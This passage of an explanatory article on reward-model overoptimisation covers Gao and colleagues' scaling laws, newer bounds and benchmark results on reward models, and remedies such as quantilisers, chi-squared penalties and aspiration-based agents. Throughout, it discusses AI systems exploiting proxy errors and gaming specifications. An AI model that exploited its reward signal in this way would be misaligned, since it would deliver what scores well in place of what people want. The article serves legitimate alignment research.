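A larger α makes the gold score rise more steeply at first, and a larger β makes it fall sooner. Each method has its own values of α and β. A gold score of zero is the original model's average, so the chance baseline here is one unoptimised answer from that model.

The formulas also show when optimisation becomes worse than chance. Best-of-n peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence of its peak. Reinforcement learning returns to zero at 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. If best-of-n did best with 100 draws, it would take about 5 million draws to become no better than an ordinary answer. This extrapolates well beyond the data, since the largest experiment used 60,000 draws, but it suggests that optimising against a reward model like these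 can keep beating chance long after the best point.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, and it then accurately predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less secure, because it implies an infinitely steep rise at the start.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. The size of the model writing the answers mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because its answers were better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

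Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, so KL divergence isn't a good way to compare the two methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods' curves looked similar, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

### Below 2,000 comparisons

Proxies of every size did little better than guessing when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Gao and colleagues measured performance as the average of −log *q* on held-out comparisons, where *q* is the probability that the proxy gives to the winning answer. Guessing gives 0.693.

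| Training data | Average error |
|---|---|
| None (guessing) | 0.693 |
| 2,000 comparisons | 0.686 |
| The same 2,000, four times over | 0.684 |
| 8,000 different comparisons | 0.655 |

Training on four times as many different comparisons substantially improved the gold score after optimisation, but training on the same comparisons four times did not improve it. Larger proxy reward models improved faster with more data once past the threshold, but they didn't need much less data to reach it. This last result contradicted other findings inside OpenAI, so Gao and colleagues warn that it may be specific to their set-up.

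A ranking of 20 answers gives 190 pairs, far below this threshold. Decision analysts can work with so few because they decide in advance which criteria matter and whether more of each is better or worse, but a reward model has to learn both from raw text.

### A riddle about a sponge

One of the test questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Gao and colleagues list the answers that a small proxy chose as the number of draws increased:

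| Draws | Chosen answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Something about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

A single question doesn't follow the average curve, but this one shows the main weakness of the method. The gold model scores the pothole higher than the sponge, and hardly any person would. The experiment measures how far the proxy departs from the gold model, but not how far the gold model departs from people's judgements or how far those judgements depart from what people want.

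The real curves could be worse than the measured ones. The gold model and the proxies were all versions of GPT-3, so they may share mistakes that people don't make, and a shared mistake doesn't lower the gold score. The gold model also gives the same response the same score every time, whereas people often change their answers to hard questions.

### How much reward can the comparisons support?

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the number of comparisons affects the result. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives one for the highest true reward that any method can achieve when it uses *M* comparisons to make a choice.

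In their model, every possible answer has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each question makes any given answer admissible with probability *p*. The chooser sees the results of *M* comparisons, whose pairs someone picked without knowing the question or the rewards, and then chooses an admissible answer. The gain is the average true reward of this choice minus that of an uninformed choice, which is the chance baseline. If the chooser's KL divergence from the uninformed policy is at most *K*, then

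$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The *K* in the formula limits the gain from searching, however good the information is. The other term limits the gain from information:

1. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different answers, and on average at most 2*pM* of them are admissible for the question at hand.
2. The chooser knows nothing about any other answer, so choosing one gives an average reward.
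3. The gain therefore can't exceed what the chooser would get by always finding the best of the compared answers that are admissible. The highest of many normal values grows very slowly with their number.

If 1% of answers are admissible for a typical question, the bound gives these limits:

| Comparisons | Largest possible gain | Draws at which best-of-n reaches this limit |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 2.3σ | 34 |
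| 6,000 | 3.1σ | 330 |
| 60,000 | 3.8σ | 3,300 |
| 600,000 | 4.3σ | 33,000 |
| 6 million | 4.8σ | 330,000 |

Each tenfold increase in comparisons helps less than the one before. The last column shows the useful number of draws, which grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. Beyond that number, a chooser has more answers to pick from but no information about which are better.

Aouad and colleagues also prove that an analyst can come close to the bound by taking about √(2*M*) answers and comparing every pair, which is enough to rank them all. When *M* is large, the gain is within a factor of √2 of the bound. Noise that follows the Bradley–Terry formula weakens the guarantee, but the gain still grows in the same way.

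This theory explains why true reward stops rising under stronger optimisation, but not why it falls. The proxy in the proof gives each answer its expected true reward given the comparisons. Selecting more strongly by such a proxy never lowers average true reward, though the gains level off. The fall in the 2022 curves must therefore come from proxies that rate some answers more highly than the comparisons justify, and a better method of fitting the proxy could in principle prevent the fall.

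Like the theorem by Marklund and colleagues, the bound assumes that rewards are independent. With 65 comparisons, it limits the gain to 3.1σ, even if every answer is admissible. For a person whose utility is linear in ten known features, the same number of well-chosen questions can yield a gain of about 4.9σ when there are a million outcomes. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether Marklund and colleagues' rule describes real reward models.

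### Testing the rule with newer models

Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold model. The proxies were Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Each proxy then chose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions. The researchers averaged the gold scores of its choices for each number of answers drawn, and recorded the highest average.

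For the smallest proxy, this peak grew almost exactly in line with √(log *M*), which accounted for 99.2% of the variation between training sets, compared with 80.3% for √*M* and 57.1% for *M*. Log *M* accounted for 99.0%, which is too close to tell which of the two fits better from the smallest proxy alone. For the larger proxies, √(log *M*) fits better when the labels contain no noise. When noise reversed about a third of the labels, the fit was slightly looser, at about 95% to 96%.

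This makes the threshold of 2,000 comparisons look less general. The newer experiments start at 600, and a flat stretch up to 2,000 would have prevented such a close fit. Newer language models probably know more about what makes an answer good before they see any comparisons.

The peaks somewhat overstate what a developer could achieve, because the researchers found each one by looking at the gold scores. A developer who can't see true utility doesn't know when to stop. The experiment added comparisons by adding questions, with 300 pairs per question, so the benefit of more comparisons may come partly from the greater variety of questions. Like the 2022 study, it used no human labels. It also didn't train any model against the proxies, and only selected or reweighted answers that the original model had already written.

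### Accuracy and its chance level

Benchmarks test reward models on answers whose quality someone has checked. As with hit rates, the score expected from guessing depends on the number of answers per question. In most of *RewardBench 2*, a reward model must score the one right answer above three wrong ones, so guessing gets 25%. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) has two answers per question, so guessing gets 50%.

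| Test | Chance | Score | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RewardBench 2*, average | 25% | 84.1% | Skywork-Reward-V2 (2025) |
| – factual accuracy | 25% | 84.6% | the same |
| – following precise instructions | 25% | 66.3% | the same |
| – safety | 25% | 96.7% | the same |
| *RM-Bench*, average | 50% | 70.1% | Skywork-Reward (2024) |
| *RM-Bench*, style against content | 50% | 46.6% | the same |

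The highest average in the 2025 comparison was 84.1%, and newer models may do better. Picking the right answer out of four is harder than ordering a pair. A model that picks the right answer 84.6% of the time correctly orders between 85% and 95% of the pairs that contain a right and a wrong answer, depending on how many wrong answers it ranks above the right one when it fails.

The 46.6% comes from a deliberately difficult test. Liu and colleagues had the same language model write both the right and the wrong answer to most questions, so that a reward model couldn't pick the right one just by favouring a stronger model's writing. They produced each answer in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. In the hard comparisons, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

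In one example, a correct one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered its score only to 4.47. A longer version of the wrong sentence scored 4.66.

An accuracy of 46.6% on these pairs is worse than a coin flip, and it shows that style and content had about equal influence on the reward model. A proxy that always preferred the more elaborate answer would get 0% here, and 100% on pairs where the right answer had the more elaborate style. The influence of style is a serious problem for anyone who searches for the answer with the highest reward, because the search can raise the reward by changing the style alone.

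### Picking answers and training a model

A reward model's benchmark accuracy is a much better predictor of how well it picks answers than of how well it works for training another model. *RewardBench 2* tested both uses. In the test of picking, 113 reward models each chose the answer they rated best out of 16 for questions from seven other tests. The correlation between benchmark score and the quality of the chosen answers was 0.87.

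This result comes from a test in which a fairly weak model wrote the answers. Stronger models gave so many right answers that the choice of reward model made little difference. The correlation therefore applies when the available answers vary a lot in quality.

For training, they used 17 reward models to train the same language model, Tulu 3 8B, by reinforcement learning. It scored 54.1 on average before training. These six cases show the pattern:

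| Reward model | Benchmark score (chance 25) | Best of 16 | After training (start 54.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on a different model, Llama | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Built on Tulu, highest score | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Built on Tulu, lower score | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Reversed labels, mild effect | 42.0 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| Reversed labels, strong effect | 21.9 | 39.7 | 54.2 |
| Reversed labels, strongest effect | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

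The last two columns come from different sets of tests, so scores can only be compared within a column. The reward model with the highest benchmark score was the best at picking answers but almost useless for training. Among reward models built on Tulu and trained normally, raising the benchmark score from 49.8 to 68.7 made no clear difference to the trained model.

The bottom rows are close to a direct test of optimising against an uninformative proxy. A reward model that scored slightly below chance left the language model's score unchanged, and one that scored far below chance lowered it by 16 points. The results might have been worse with a fixed stopping point, because the researchers report the best version saved during each run.

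These results probably explain some of the disagreement between earlier studies, including why Wen and colleagues found a weak correlation between reward models' accuracy and the performance of the models optimised with them. According to the researchers, a reward model works best for training when it is built on a model related to the one it trains and was itself trained on similar questions. The reward models that gave poor training results here also scored well on other benchmarks, including *RM-Bench*, so the problem isn't specific to one test.

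### Why a more accurate proxy can train a worse model

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also uses the gaps between them. Suppose a language model gives three answers equally often, and a developer can train it on either of two proxies:

| Answer | True utility | First proxy | Second proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.51 | 1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0.49 | 0.1 |

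The first proxy orders every pair correctly, while the second puts C above B. But the first steps of training raise true utility in proportion to its covariance with the proxy, which is 0.0033 for the first proxy and 0.15 for the second. True utility therefore rises about 45 times as fast at the start of training on the less accurate proxy. With best-of-n, only the proxy's ranking matters, not the gaps between its scores, so the first proxy does at least as well for any number of draws.

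Razin and colleagues prove more generally that if a proxy gives nearly equal scores to the answers a model is likely to write, training is slow however accurate the proxy is. The time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the variance of those scores, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes the minimum time 10 times longer. The variance also depends on the language model, since a proxy may separate one model's answers clearly and hardly distinguish another's. This may partly explain why the reward model built on Llama trained Tulu so badly.

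They tested the idea on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, again with a reward model in place of people. One proxy ranked answers exactly as the gold model did, so it was 100% accurate, but its scores were closer together. It raised the gold score much more slowly than proxies that ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the model's own answers correctly. After one pass through the training questions, the gain in gold score had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance of a proxy's scores and −0.28 with its accuracy on the model's own answers.

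The negative correlation may not hold generally, because the squeezed proxy was artificial and the experiment compared only a few proxies. The less accurate proxies worked better at first, even better than training on the gold model itself, but their gold scores levelled off sooner and could then fall. In another test, training on a publicly available reward model with high variance and low accuracy raised that model's score the most but did not achieve a higher gold score.

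### Training a new agent on the same reward

A learned reward can also work for the agent that helped to produce it and fail for a new one. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied the method that Christiano and colleagues used to teach a robot backflips. In this method, an agent trains on the learned reward while it supplies new behaviour for people to compare. McKinney and colleagues then froze the reward and trained a new agent on it from scratch. They simulated the human comparisons from a known true reward, so they could check both agents against it.

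In one task, researchers used 2,000 comparisons to teach a simulated two-legged robot to run. The longer the original agent trained between rounds of comparisons, the better it did, but the worse the new agent did. McKinney and colleagues think this is because the comparisons cover mostly good behaviour when the original agent is well trained. A new agent starts with bad behaviour, and the comparisons contain little information about how to improve from there.

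In a simpler task, an agent in a grid of two rooms earns reward by staying in the inner one. The original agents rarely entered the outer room, so few comparisons covered it, and the learned reward sometimes gave squares there very high values by accident. Some new agents did much better than the original ones, but almost as many earned close to nothing. Averaging five learned rewards prevented these failures.

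Both tasks are small, and in a third task, a plain grid with one room, training the original agent for longer did not clearly harm new agents. The results still show that success during training doesn't establish that a learned function represents the person's preferences. The comparisons may have steered one agent to good behaviour without producing a function that another agent could safely maximise.

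### Asking for new comparisons

Developers can collect new comparisons as the model changes, so that the proxy keeps learning about the answers it has to score. Razin and colleagues report figures that show what such comparisons change. They trained five proxies on different mixtures of the model's own answers and answers from a standard dataset:

| Questions with the model's own answers | Accuracy on the model's own answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers | Variance of scores |
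|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.31 |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.56 |
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.63 |

A proxy trained only on the dataset looks much better on the dataset's answers, but it will score different answers when it is used to train the model. Such proxies trained the model poorly and tended to lower the gold score. An even mixture kept most of both advantages.

Gao and colleagues worked out what repeated rounds would achieve if α and β stayed the same in every round and the distances added up. Splitting a total distance *d* into *k* rounds, each with a newly trained proxy, would give a gold score of

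$$d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k).$$

This is *k* times the gain from one round of length *d*/*k*, so ten rounds would raise the highest achievable gold score tenfold. The score can't keep rising with the number of rounds indefinitely, and Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail when the rounds become too short. Later rounds probably also gain less than the first, because the easiest improvements have already been made.

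Ten rounds would need about ten times as many comparisons in total. Under the rule that Aouad and colleagues derive, collecting that many in advance would raise the limit only slightly. But their bound doesn't apply to repeated rounds, because it assumes that someone picks all the pairs without knowing anything about the rewards. A developer who collects comparisons in rounds can ask about the answers that the current proxy rates highest, where its mistakes do the most harm.

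The retraining experiments suggest a limit to this approach. The running robot's reward was learned from 50 rounds of comparisons, but it still failed to train new agents well when the original agent had practised for long periods between rounds. New comparisons improve the reward for behaviour the current agent produces, so a developer who plans to reuse the reward also needs comparisons of behaviour the agent has stopped producing.

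## What makes choosing by a learned proxy more reliable?

The flat-hunter could have avoided the warehouse floor by looking at it before she signed the lease. Checking the outcome that the proxy rates highest is the cheapest remedy, and it can also reveal what is wrong with the proxy. Suppose she says that she prefers flat P to the warehouse floor, and the programmer adds this answer to her ranking. P scores higher only if

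$$50w - 20 > 140w - 60,$$

which requires *w* to be below 0.44. Her original ranking requires it to be above 1.25. No weight satisfies both, so the programmer learns that the function lacks something she cares about. Comparisons of random listings would probably not have shown this, because nearly all of them have windows.

Other remedies improve the ranked examples, take account of what they leave uncertain, or limit the search.

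### Asking about the outcomes that matter

The examples should resemble the outcomes that the chooser will face, as they did for the reward models trained on a language model's own answers. An analyst can do better still by choosing each question to separate the functions that fit the answers so far. Two listings show how:

| Listing | Value if *w* = 1.25 | Value if *w* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X: 70 m², 60 min | 27.5 | 80 |
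| Y: 50 m², 28 min | 34.5 | 72 |

X scores higher if *w* is above 1.6, and Y if it is below, so her choice between them narrows the possible weights to either 1.25–1.6 or 1.6–2. Asking whether she prefers a large flat nearby to a small one far away wouldn't narrow them, since every possible weight gives the same answer. The question should also involve flats she might take. Fitted functions may disagree about two awful flats, but resolving that wouldn't change her choice.

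This method can't find a mistake that all the fitted functions share. None of them includes windows, so they all rank the warehouse floor the same way and the analyst never asks about it. Asking about the option the proxy currently ranks highest does catch that mistake, so it makes sense to do both.

Both methods rely on the person's judgement where it is weakest. The questions on which the fitted functions disagree are often close calls, where people's answers are least stable. An outcome with a very high proxy value may also look better than it is. If the photographs of the warehouse don't show that windows are missing, she may say she loves it, and the new comparison will reinforce the error.

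### Keeping every function that fits

An analyst can avoid picking one weight between 1.25 and 2 by using robust ordinal regression, a method Greco and colleagues built on UTA that keeps every function that reproduces the ranking. One outcome is *necessarily* preferred to another if all of these functions rate it at least as high, and *possibly* preferred if at least one does. A linear program checks a pair by finding the smallest advantage that any compatible function gives the first outcome over the second. The preference is necessary if that advantage is zero or more.

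A flat of 55 m² with a 30-minute commute is necessarily preferred to Y, because it scores at least 4.25 more under every possible weight. The program can therefore discard Y if the 55 m² flat is available. But it shouldn't choose between X and Y without asking her, because either preference is possible.

However, agreement among the fitted functions is only as reliable as the features they use. The warehouse floor scores 115 to 220 and P scores 42.5 to 80, so the warehouse floor is necessarily preferred.

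Now suppose the programmer adds a term for windows, with a weight of zero or more. All four ranked flats had windows, so her ranking doesn't limit this weight. The warehouse beats P only if the weight is less than 90*w* − 40, which is between 72.5 and 140. Some compatible functions now rank P above the warehouse, so the program no longer accepts the warehouse without asking.

If the analyst keeps every function that fits the ranked examples, those functions may agree on very little. With 65 free coefficients and 19 inequalities, there is practically no new pair that they all order the same way, unless the analyst also knows which features are good.

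A chooser who has to decide anyway can average over the compatible functions or compare their worst cases. Y has the better worst case, 34.5 against 27.5. If every *w* from 1.25 to 2 is equally likely, X has the better average, 53.75 against 53.25. If the programmer had instead fixed the weight on size at 1 and varied the weight on commuting evenly between 0.5 and 0.8, the functions would produce exactly the same orders, but Y would have the better average, 31.8 against 31. Her ranking doesn't determine how to scale the functions or how likely each one is, so the average partly reflects the programmer's choices.

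Nobody can list all the neural networks that fit a set of comparisons, so developers train an ensemble of several networks, with different random starting points or samples of the data, and treat their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. An ensemble helps with accidental errors. For example, McKinney and colleagues avoided the failures in the two-room grid by averaging five learned rewards. It doesn't help much with errors that come from the comparisons. If people favor a spurious feature in their comparisons, all the networks will probably learn to reward it.

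### Subtracting a margin for error

A more cautious rule is to subtract a margin from each proxy value, with a wider margin where the proxy is less certain, and choose the highest result. This result is a lower confidence bound. Let *b*(*x*) be the margin for outcome *x*, and suppose the proxy is never wrong by more than the margin. If *x̂* is the choice and *x*\* is the best outcome, then

$$U(\hat x)\ \ge\ V(\hat x)-b(\hat x)\ \ge\ V(x^*)-b(x^*)\ \ge\ U(x^*)-2b(x^*).$$

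The outer steps use the assumption about the margins, and the middle step holds because *x̂* has the highest lower bound. Regret is therefore at most 2*b*(*x*\*), however wrong the proxy is about other outcomes. If the margin is 0.05 for the best outcome and 0.6 for a strange one, the cautious rule can lose at most 0.1. A chooser that only maximised the proxy might take the strange outcome and lose up to 0.65.

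This is why a cautious chooser's examples need only cover outcomes similar to the best one. If the best outcome is as unfamiliar as the strange one, the guarantee is weak, and the rule will tend to pick a familiar but mediocre outcome.

In Gans's example with three possible answers, small margins are enough to make the program choose the first answer over the bad third one. Among 1,000 ordinary answers, about 490 are the first and only 20 are the third. If margins shrink with the square root of the number of examples, the third answer's margin is about five times the first's. The proxy rates the third answer only 0.02 higher, so the program chooses the first when the margins are just over 0.025 for the third and 0.005 for the first.

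The rule works here partly by luck, because the bad answer happens to be the rare one. If the bad answer had been common and the good one rare, the margins would have made the choice worse. The proxy's real errors on these answers are 0.24 and 0.28, far larger than the margins, because the errors come from a spurious feature rather than a shortage of data.

### Correcting for the proxy's own errors

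An agent with a correct model of its errors avoids the Goodhart effect on average. It replaces each proxy value with the true utility it should expect, given everything it knows. If its beliefs are correct, outcomes with a corrected value of 5, for example, have an average true utility of 5. Selecting for higher corrected values therefore raises average true utility, however hard the agent searches, though individual choices can still turn out badly.

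For example, suppose true utility follows a standard normal distribution and the proxy adds a normal error. The error has a standard deviation of 0.5 for ordinary flats and 3 for strange ones. The correction divides a proxy value by 1 plus the variance of its error:

| Flat | Proxy value | Corrected value | Corrected value if the agent assumes 0.5 for all flats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
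| Strange | 5 | 0.5 | 4 |

The agent with the correct model takes the ordinary flat. The agent with the wrong model takes the strange one, expecting a value of 4 but getting 0.5 on average. If the errors had the same spread for all flats, the correction would shrink every value by the same factor and leave the choice unchanged.

The correction would have a large effect in the shopping model, where the agent divides a household's budget. If the spread of true values is η = 1 and the spread of errors is σ = 3, the correct agent raises each estimate to the power η²/(η² + σ²), or 0.1, before dividing the money. When its estimate for rice is 100 times its estimate for soap, it spends only 1.6 times as much on rice as on soap, while an uncorrected agent spends 100 times as much. An agent that believes σ is 1 spends 10 times as much, so overconfidence undoes much of the correction.

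For a language model, a developer can get part of this benefit by calibrating the scores. A calibrated score of 0.8 means that 80% of the ordinary answers with that score are acceptable. Best-of-n chooses by score alone, so 80% of the chosen answers with that score are acceptable too. Drawing more answers then can't make the choice worse on average. In Gans's example, calibration would replace the scores 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64 with 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the program would choose correctly. But the developer first has to find the bad answer, which appears only about twice in 100 ordinary answers. Calibration on ordinary answers also isn't guaranteed to hold once training changes the model, because the new model may produce different answers with the same scores.

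Gans recommends training scoring models to estimate the probability that an answer is acceptable, then applying preferences through thresholds or selection. He proves that, under certain conditions on how training rewards information, this is at least as good as building one set of preferences into the scoring model. It also makes the preferences easier to change, whereas a language model trained hard for one balance of helpfulness and safety will rarely produce answers suited to a different balance. But the approach depends on people using the probabilities well, and Gans cites a study in which radiologists often overrode confident, well-calibrated AI predictions with less accurate judgements.

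### Drawing from the top tenth

The remaining remedies assume that the proxy has unknown errors and limit how far a search can exploit them. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantiliser, which ranks the outcomes in the base distribution by proxy value and draws one at random from the top fraction *q*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains the motivation with the example of a program that is supposed to make money on the stock market and doesn't account for whether it causes a crash.

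A quantiliser has a simple guarantee. Restricting a distribution to a fraction *q* of its outcomes makes none of them more than 1/*q* times as likely. If every outcome *x* has some hidden cost *c*(*x*) that is never negative, then

$$\text{expected cost}\ \le\ \sum_x \frac{D(x)}{q}\,c(x)\ =\ \frac{1}{q}\times\text{expected cost under the base distribution } D.$$

With *q* = 0.1, the expected harm is at most ten times that of an ordinary draw from the base distribution. This bound is reassuring about disasters that almost never happen in that distribution, but not about common harms.

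In Gans's example, the top of the proxy's ranking contains the bad third answer, followed by the good first answer:

| *q* | Chance of the bad answer | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (an ordinary answer) | 2% | 0.743 |
| 0.51 | 4% | 0.88 |
| 0.25 | 8% | 0.86 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 40% | 0.70 |
| 0.02 or less | 100% | 0.40 |

The quantiliser beats an ordinary draw for any *q* between about 0.064 and 1. At *q* = 0.51 it also beats best-of-n, which reaches at most 0.844 with any number of draws. But you can't tell from the proxy's scores that 0.51 is the right choice.

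Best-of-n has a similar guarantee, because it makes no outcome more than *n* times as likely. *When to use quantilization* explains why a quantiliser gets a higher average proxy value under the same limit. If no outcome may become more than *t* times as likely, the average is highest when a program makes the best-scoring outcomes *t* times as likely and gives all the others zero probability, which is what a quantiliser with *q* = 1/*t* does. When ties are rare, best-of-10 averages the 91st percentile of proxy value, while a quantiliser with *q* = 0.1 averages the 95th.

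Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that the guarantee holds only if there is a limit on how much the proxy can *underestimate* an outcome. Suppose half of all ordinary outcomes are 100 better than their proxy values and the other half are 100 worse. The proxy's average error is zero, but the top half by proxy value may consist entirely of outcomes the proxy overestimates. If the proxy can overestimate outcomes and can also underestimate them without limit, only drawing from the base distribution itself has any guarantee.

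Carey tested quantilisers on three games in which the proxy rewarded something other than good play, such as leaning forward instead of hopping forward. The programs learned to imitate the highest-scoring part of a set of human demonstrations. They beat agents trained to maximise the proxy in all three games. They did substantially better than imitating all the demonstrations (the base distribution) only in the hopping game, and only at *q* = 0.01. They did somewhat worse in the other two games, including a pinball game that was the only case where the guarantee applied. This is probably because the programs learned from a limited number of demonstrations, so they only approximated a quantiliser.

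Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee quickly. An agent that quantilises each of ten decisions with *q* = 0.1 can make some sequence of actions 10<sup>10</sup> times as likely as it was. Applying one limit to the whole plan avoids this, but the agent then has to compare whole plans. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilisers to decisions made in steps and gives a polynomial-time algorithm. In this setting, the computation is therefore not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation.

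### Penalties that notice rare outcomes

A penalty for leaving the base distribution limits the search more smoothly. The usual KL penalty grows with the logarithm of the factor by which the new policy changes an outcome's probability. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend the chi-squared divergence, which grows with the factor itself. It equals the average of that factor over the new policy's outcomes, minus 1.

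The policy that exploited heavy-tailed errors did so by producing one output in 100,000 that scored above a million. Its KL divergence was 0.0003, but its chi-squared divergence was about 100 million.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on true utility. If the proxy has a correlation of *r* with true utility on the base distribution, then for any policy that uses only outcomes the base distribution can produce,

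$$\text{gain in } U\ \ge\ \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{gain in } V-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

Both gains are relative to the base distribution, in standard deviations. The proof is short:

1. Split the proxy into a part that is *r* times true utility and a remainder that is uncorrelated with it. The remainder has a standard deviation of √(1 − *r*²).
2. A policy can raise the average of any quantity by at most √χ² of its standard deviations, so the remainder can contribute at most √((1 − *r*²)χ²) to the gain in proxy value.
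3. Any further gain in proxy value must come from true utility. Dividing by *r* converts it into a gain in *U*.

In Gans's example, *r* is 0.88. The policy that maximises the right-hand side has an average true utility of 0.87, and the theorem guarantees at least 0.83 before anyone checks its answers. For a policy that always gives the bad answer, the theorem guarantees only 0.37, close to the actual 0.40. A KL penalty of the best strength achieves 0.86 but has no such guarantee.

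The developer still has to know *r*, and measuring it on ordinary answers can miss the bad answers that matter. A sample of 50 ordinary answers has a 36% chance of containing no bad ones. In that case, the proxy would seem perfectly correlated with true utility, the formula would set the penalty to zero, and the resulting policy would always give the bad answer.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties in five simulated tasks. For agents that act over many steps, they compared penalties on the agent's choice of action with penalties on its *occupancy*, meaning how often it reaches each situation and what it does there. The difference matters because, for example, giving a patient slightly less insulin each time hardly changes the distribution of actions but can eventually take the patient's glucose level far outside the healthy range.

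| True reward | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic rules | −12.3 | −29.6 | −12.2 | −11.2 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

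Without a penalty, every agent did far worse than the base policy, which is the chance baseline here. The chi-squared penalty beat the base policy in all five tasks. Much of its advantage on glucose came from penalizing occupancy, since a KL penalty on occupancy reached −48.9. For chatbots that give a single answer, penalizing occupancy is the same as penalizing the action distribution, and the chi-squared penalty's lead of 0.13 is smaller than the KL penalty's variation between runs. These results also use each penalty at its best strength, which a developer who can't see true reward would have to guess. This matters less for the chi-squared penalty, because it tended to work well over a wider range of strengths.

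Recent work on best-of-n has reached similar conclusions. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* proposes a sampling method based on cautious estimates and proves that, unlike best-of-n, the method doesn't get worse as the number of draws grows. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* instead tunes how strongly best-of-n selects, which requires some measurements of true reward.

### Aiming for enough

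An aspiration-based agent, the kind that the SatisfIA project designs, tries to reach a target and not the highest possible value. A user might ask for an average proxy value of 0.60 in Gans's example, where ordinary answers average 0.55 and the maximum is 0.64. Several policies meet this target:

| Policy | Average proxy value | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|
| First answer 86%, second 14% | 0.60 | 0.86 |
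| Closest to ordinary answers by KL divergence | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Third answer 75%, second 25% | 0.60 | 0.45 |

The last policy is much worse than an ordinary answer, even though its target is modest. An agent with a target doesn't have to find the highest proxy value, but the target doesn't determine how the agent reaches it. So the agent needs a second rule for choosing among the policies that meet the target, such as staying close to the base distribution. With that rule, it behaves like an agent with a KL penalty, except that the user sets the proxy value and the program calculates the strength of the penalty.

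Setting a target can be an advantage when people know what a good enough result looks like. A household can say it wants its rooms at 20 °C, but it would struggle to choose a penalty strength. But if the target is too high, the agent has to search for extreme outcomes just as a maximiser would.

### Do trained systems look for the maximum at all?

Some researchers doubt that these remedies address a real problem. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) questions whether small errors in learned values would be disastrous and whether advanced AI systems would maximise a utility function. "X-risk" means existential risk, such as human extinction.

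Grace responds to an older argument that human values are fragile, because leaving out just one of them, such as the dislike of boredom, could make the best-rated future terrible. She compares this to drawing a face without a nose. A child drawing from memory might make that mistake, but a neural network trained on photographs almost never does. Of the many computer-generated faces she has seen, she recalls only one that was blatantly wrong. She thinks an AI system that learned her values as well as these networks have learned faces could plausibly act on them better than she does.

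Critics reply that Grace is comparing the wrong things. A face generator produces typical faces, whereas a planner that maximises a learned utility function searches for the outcome with the highest score. The equivalent for faces would be to search for the image that a face detector scores highest, and such searches tend to produce bizarre images. A proxy can be accurate on ordinary outcomes and still give its highest score to a bad one. Grace's comparison is good evidence that networks can learn complicated concepts from examples, including parts that nobody thought to list, but it is weak evidence about the outcomes that an intensive search would find.

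Grace's defenders answer that a useful system doesn't have to search for the maximum. Image generators that follow a prompt can combine a model of what images usually look like with a classifier that steers towards the prompt, and the results stay realistic. A planner could likewise generate plausible plans and favour the better ones. Grace describes a spectrum of systems that push towards a goal without fully maximising anything. A thermostat sits at one end, and a system that would build a mining empire to keep a room at the right temperature sits towards the other. Exact maximisation is computationally intractable, so every real system falls short of it. Neth also notes that modelling AI systems as utility maximisers is controversial.

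Grace also argues that if maximisers cause expensive side effects, buyers will prefer less goal-directed systems, just as many employers prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. She concedes that buyers may still choose more goal-directed systems than is good for society, because other people bear some of the harm.

The reward-model experiments suggest that how well a proxy chooses depends on how far the system moves from the outcomes on which the proxy is reliable, rather than on whether the system maximises the proxy exactly. Gold scores fell even under searches that came nowhere near the proxy's maximum.

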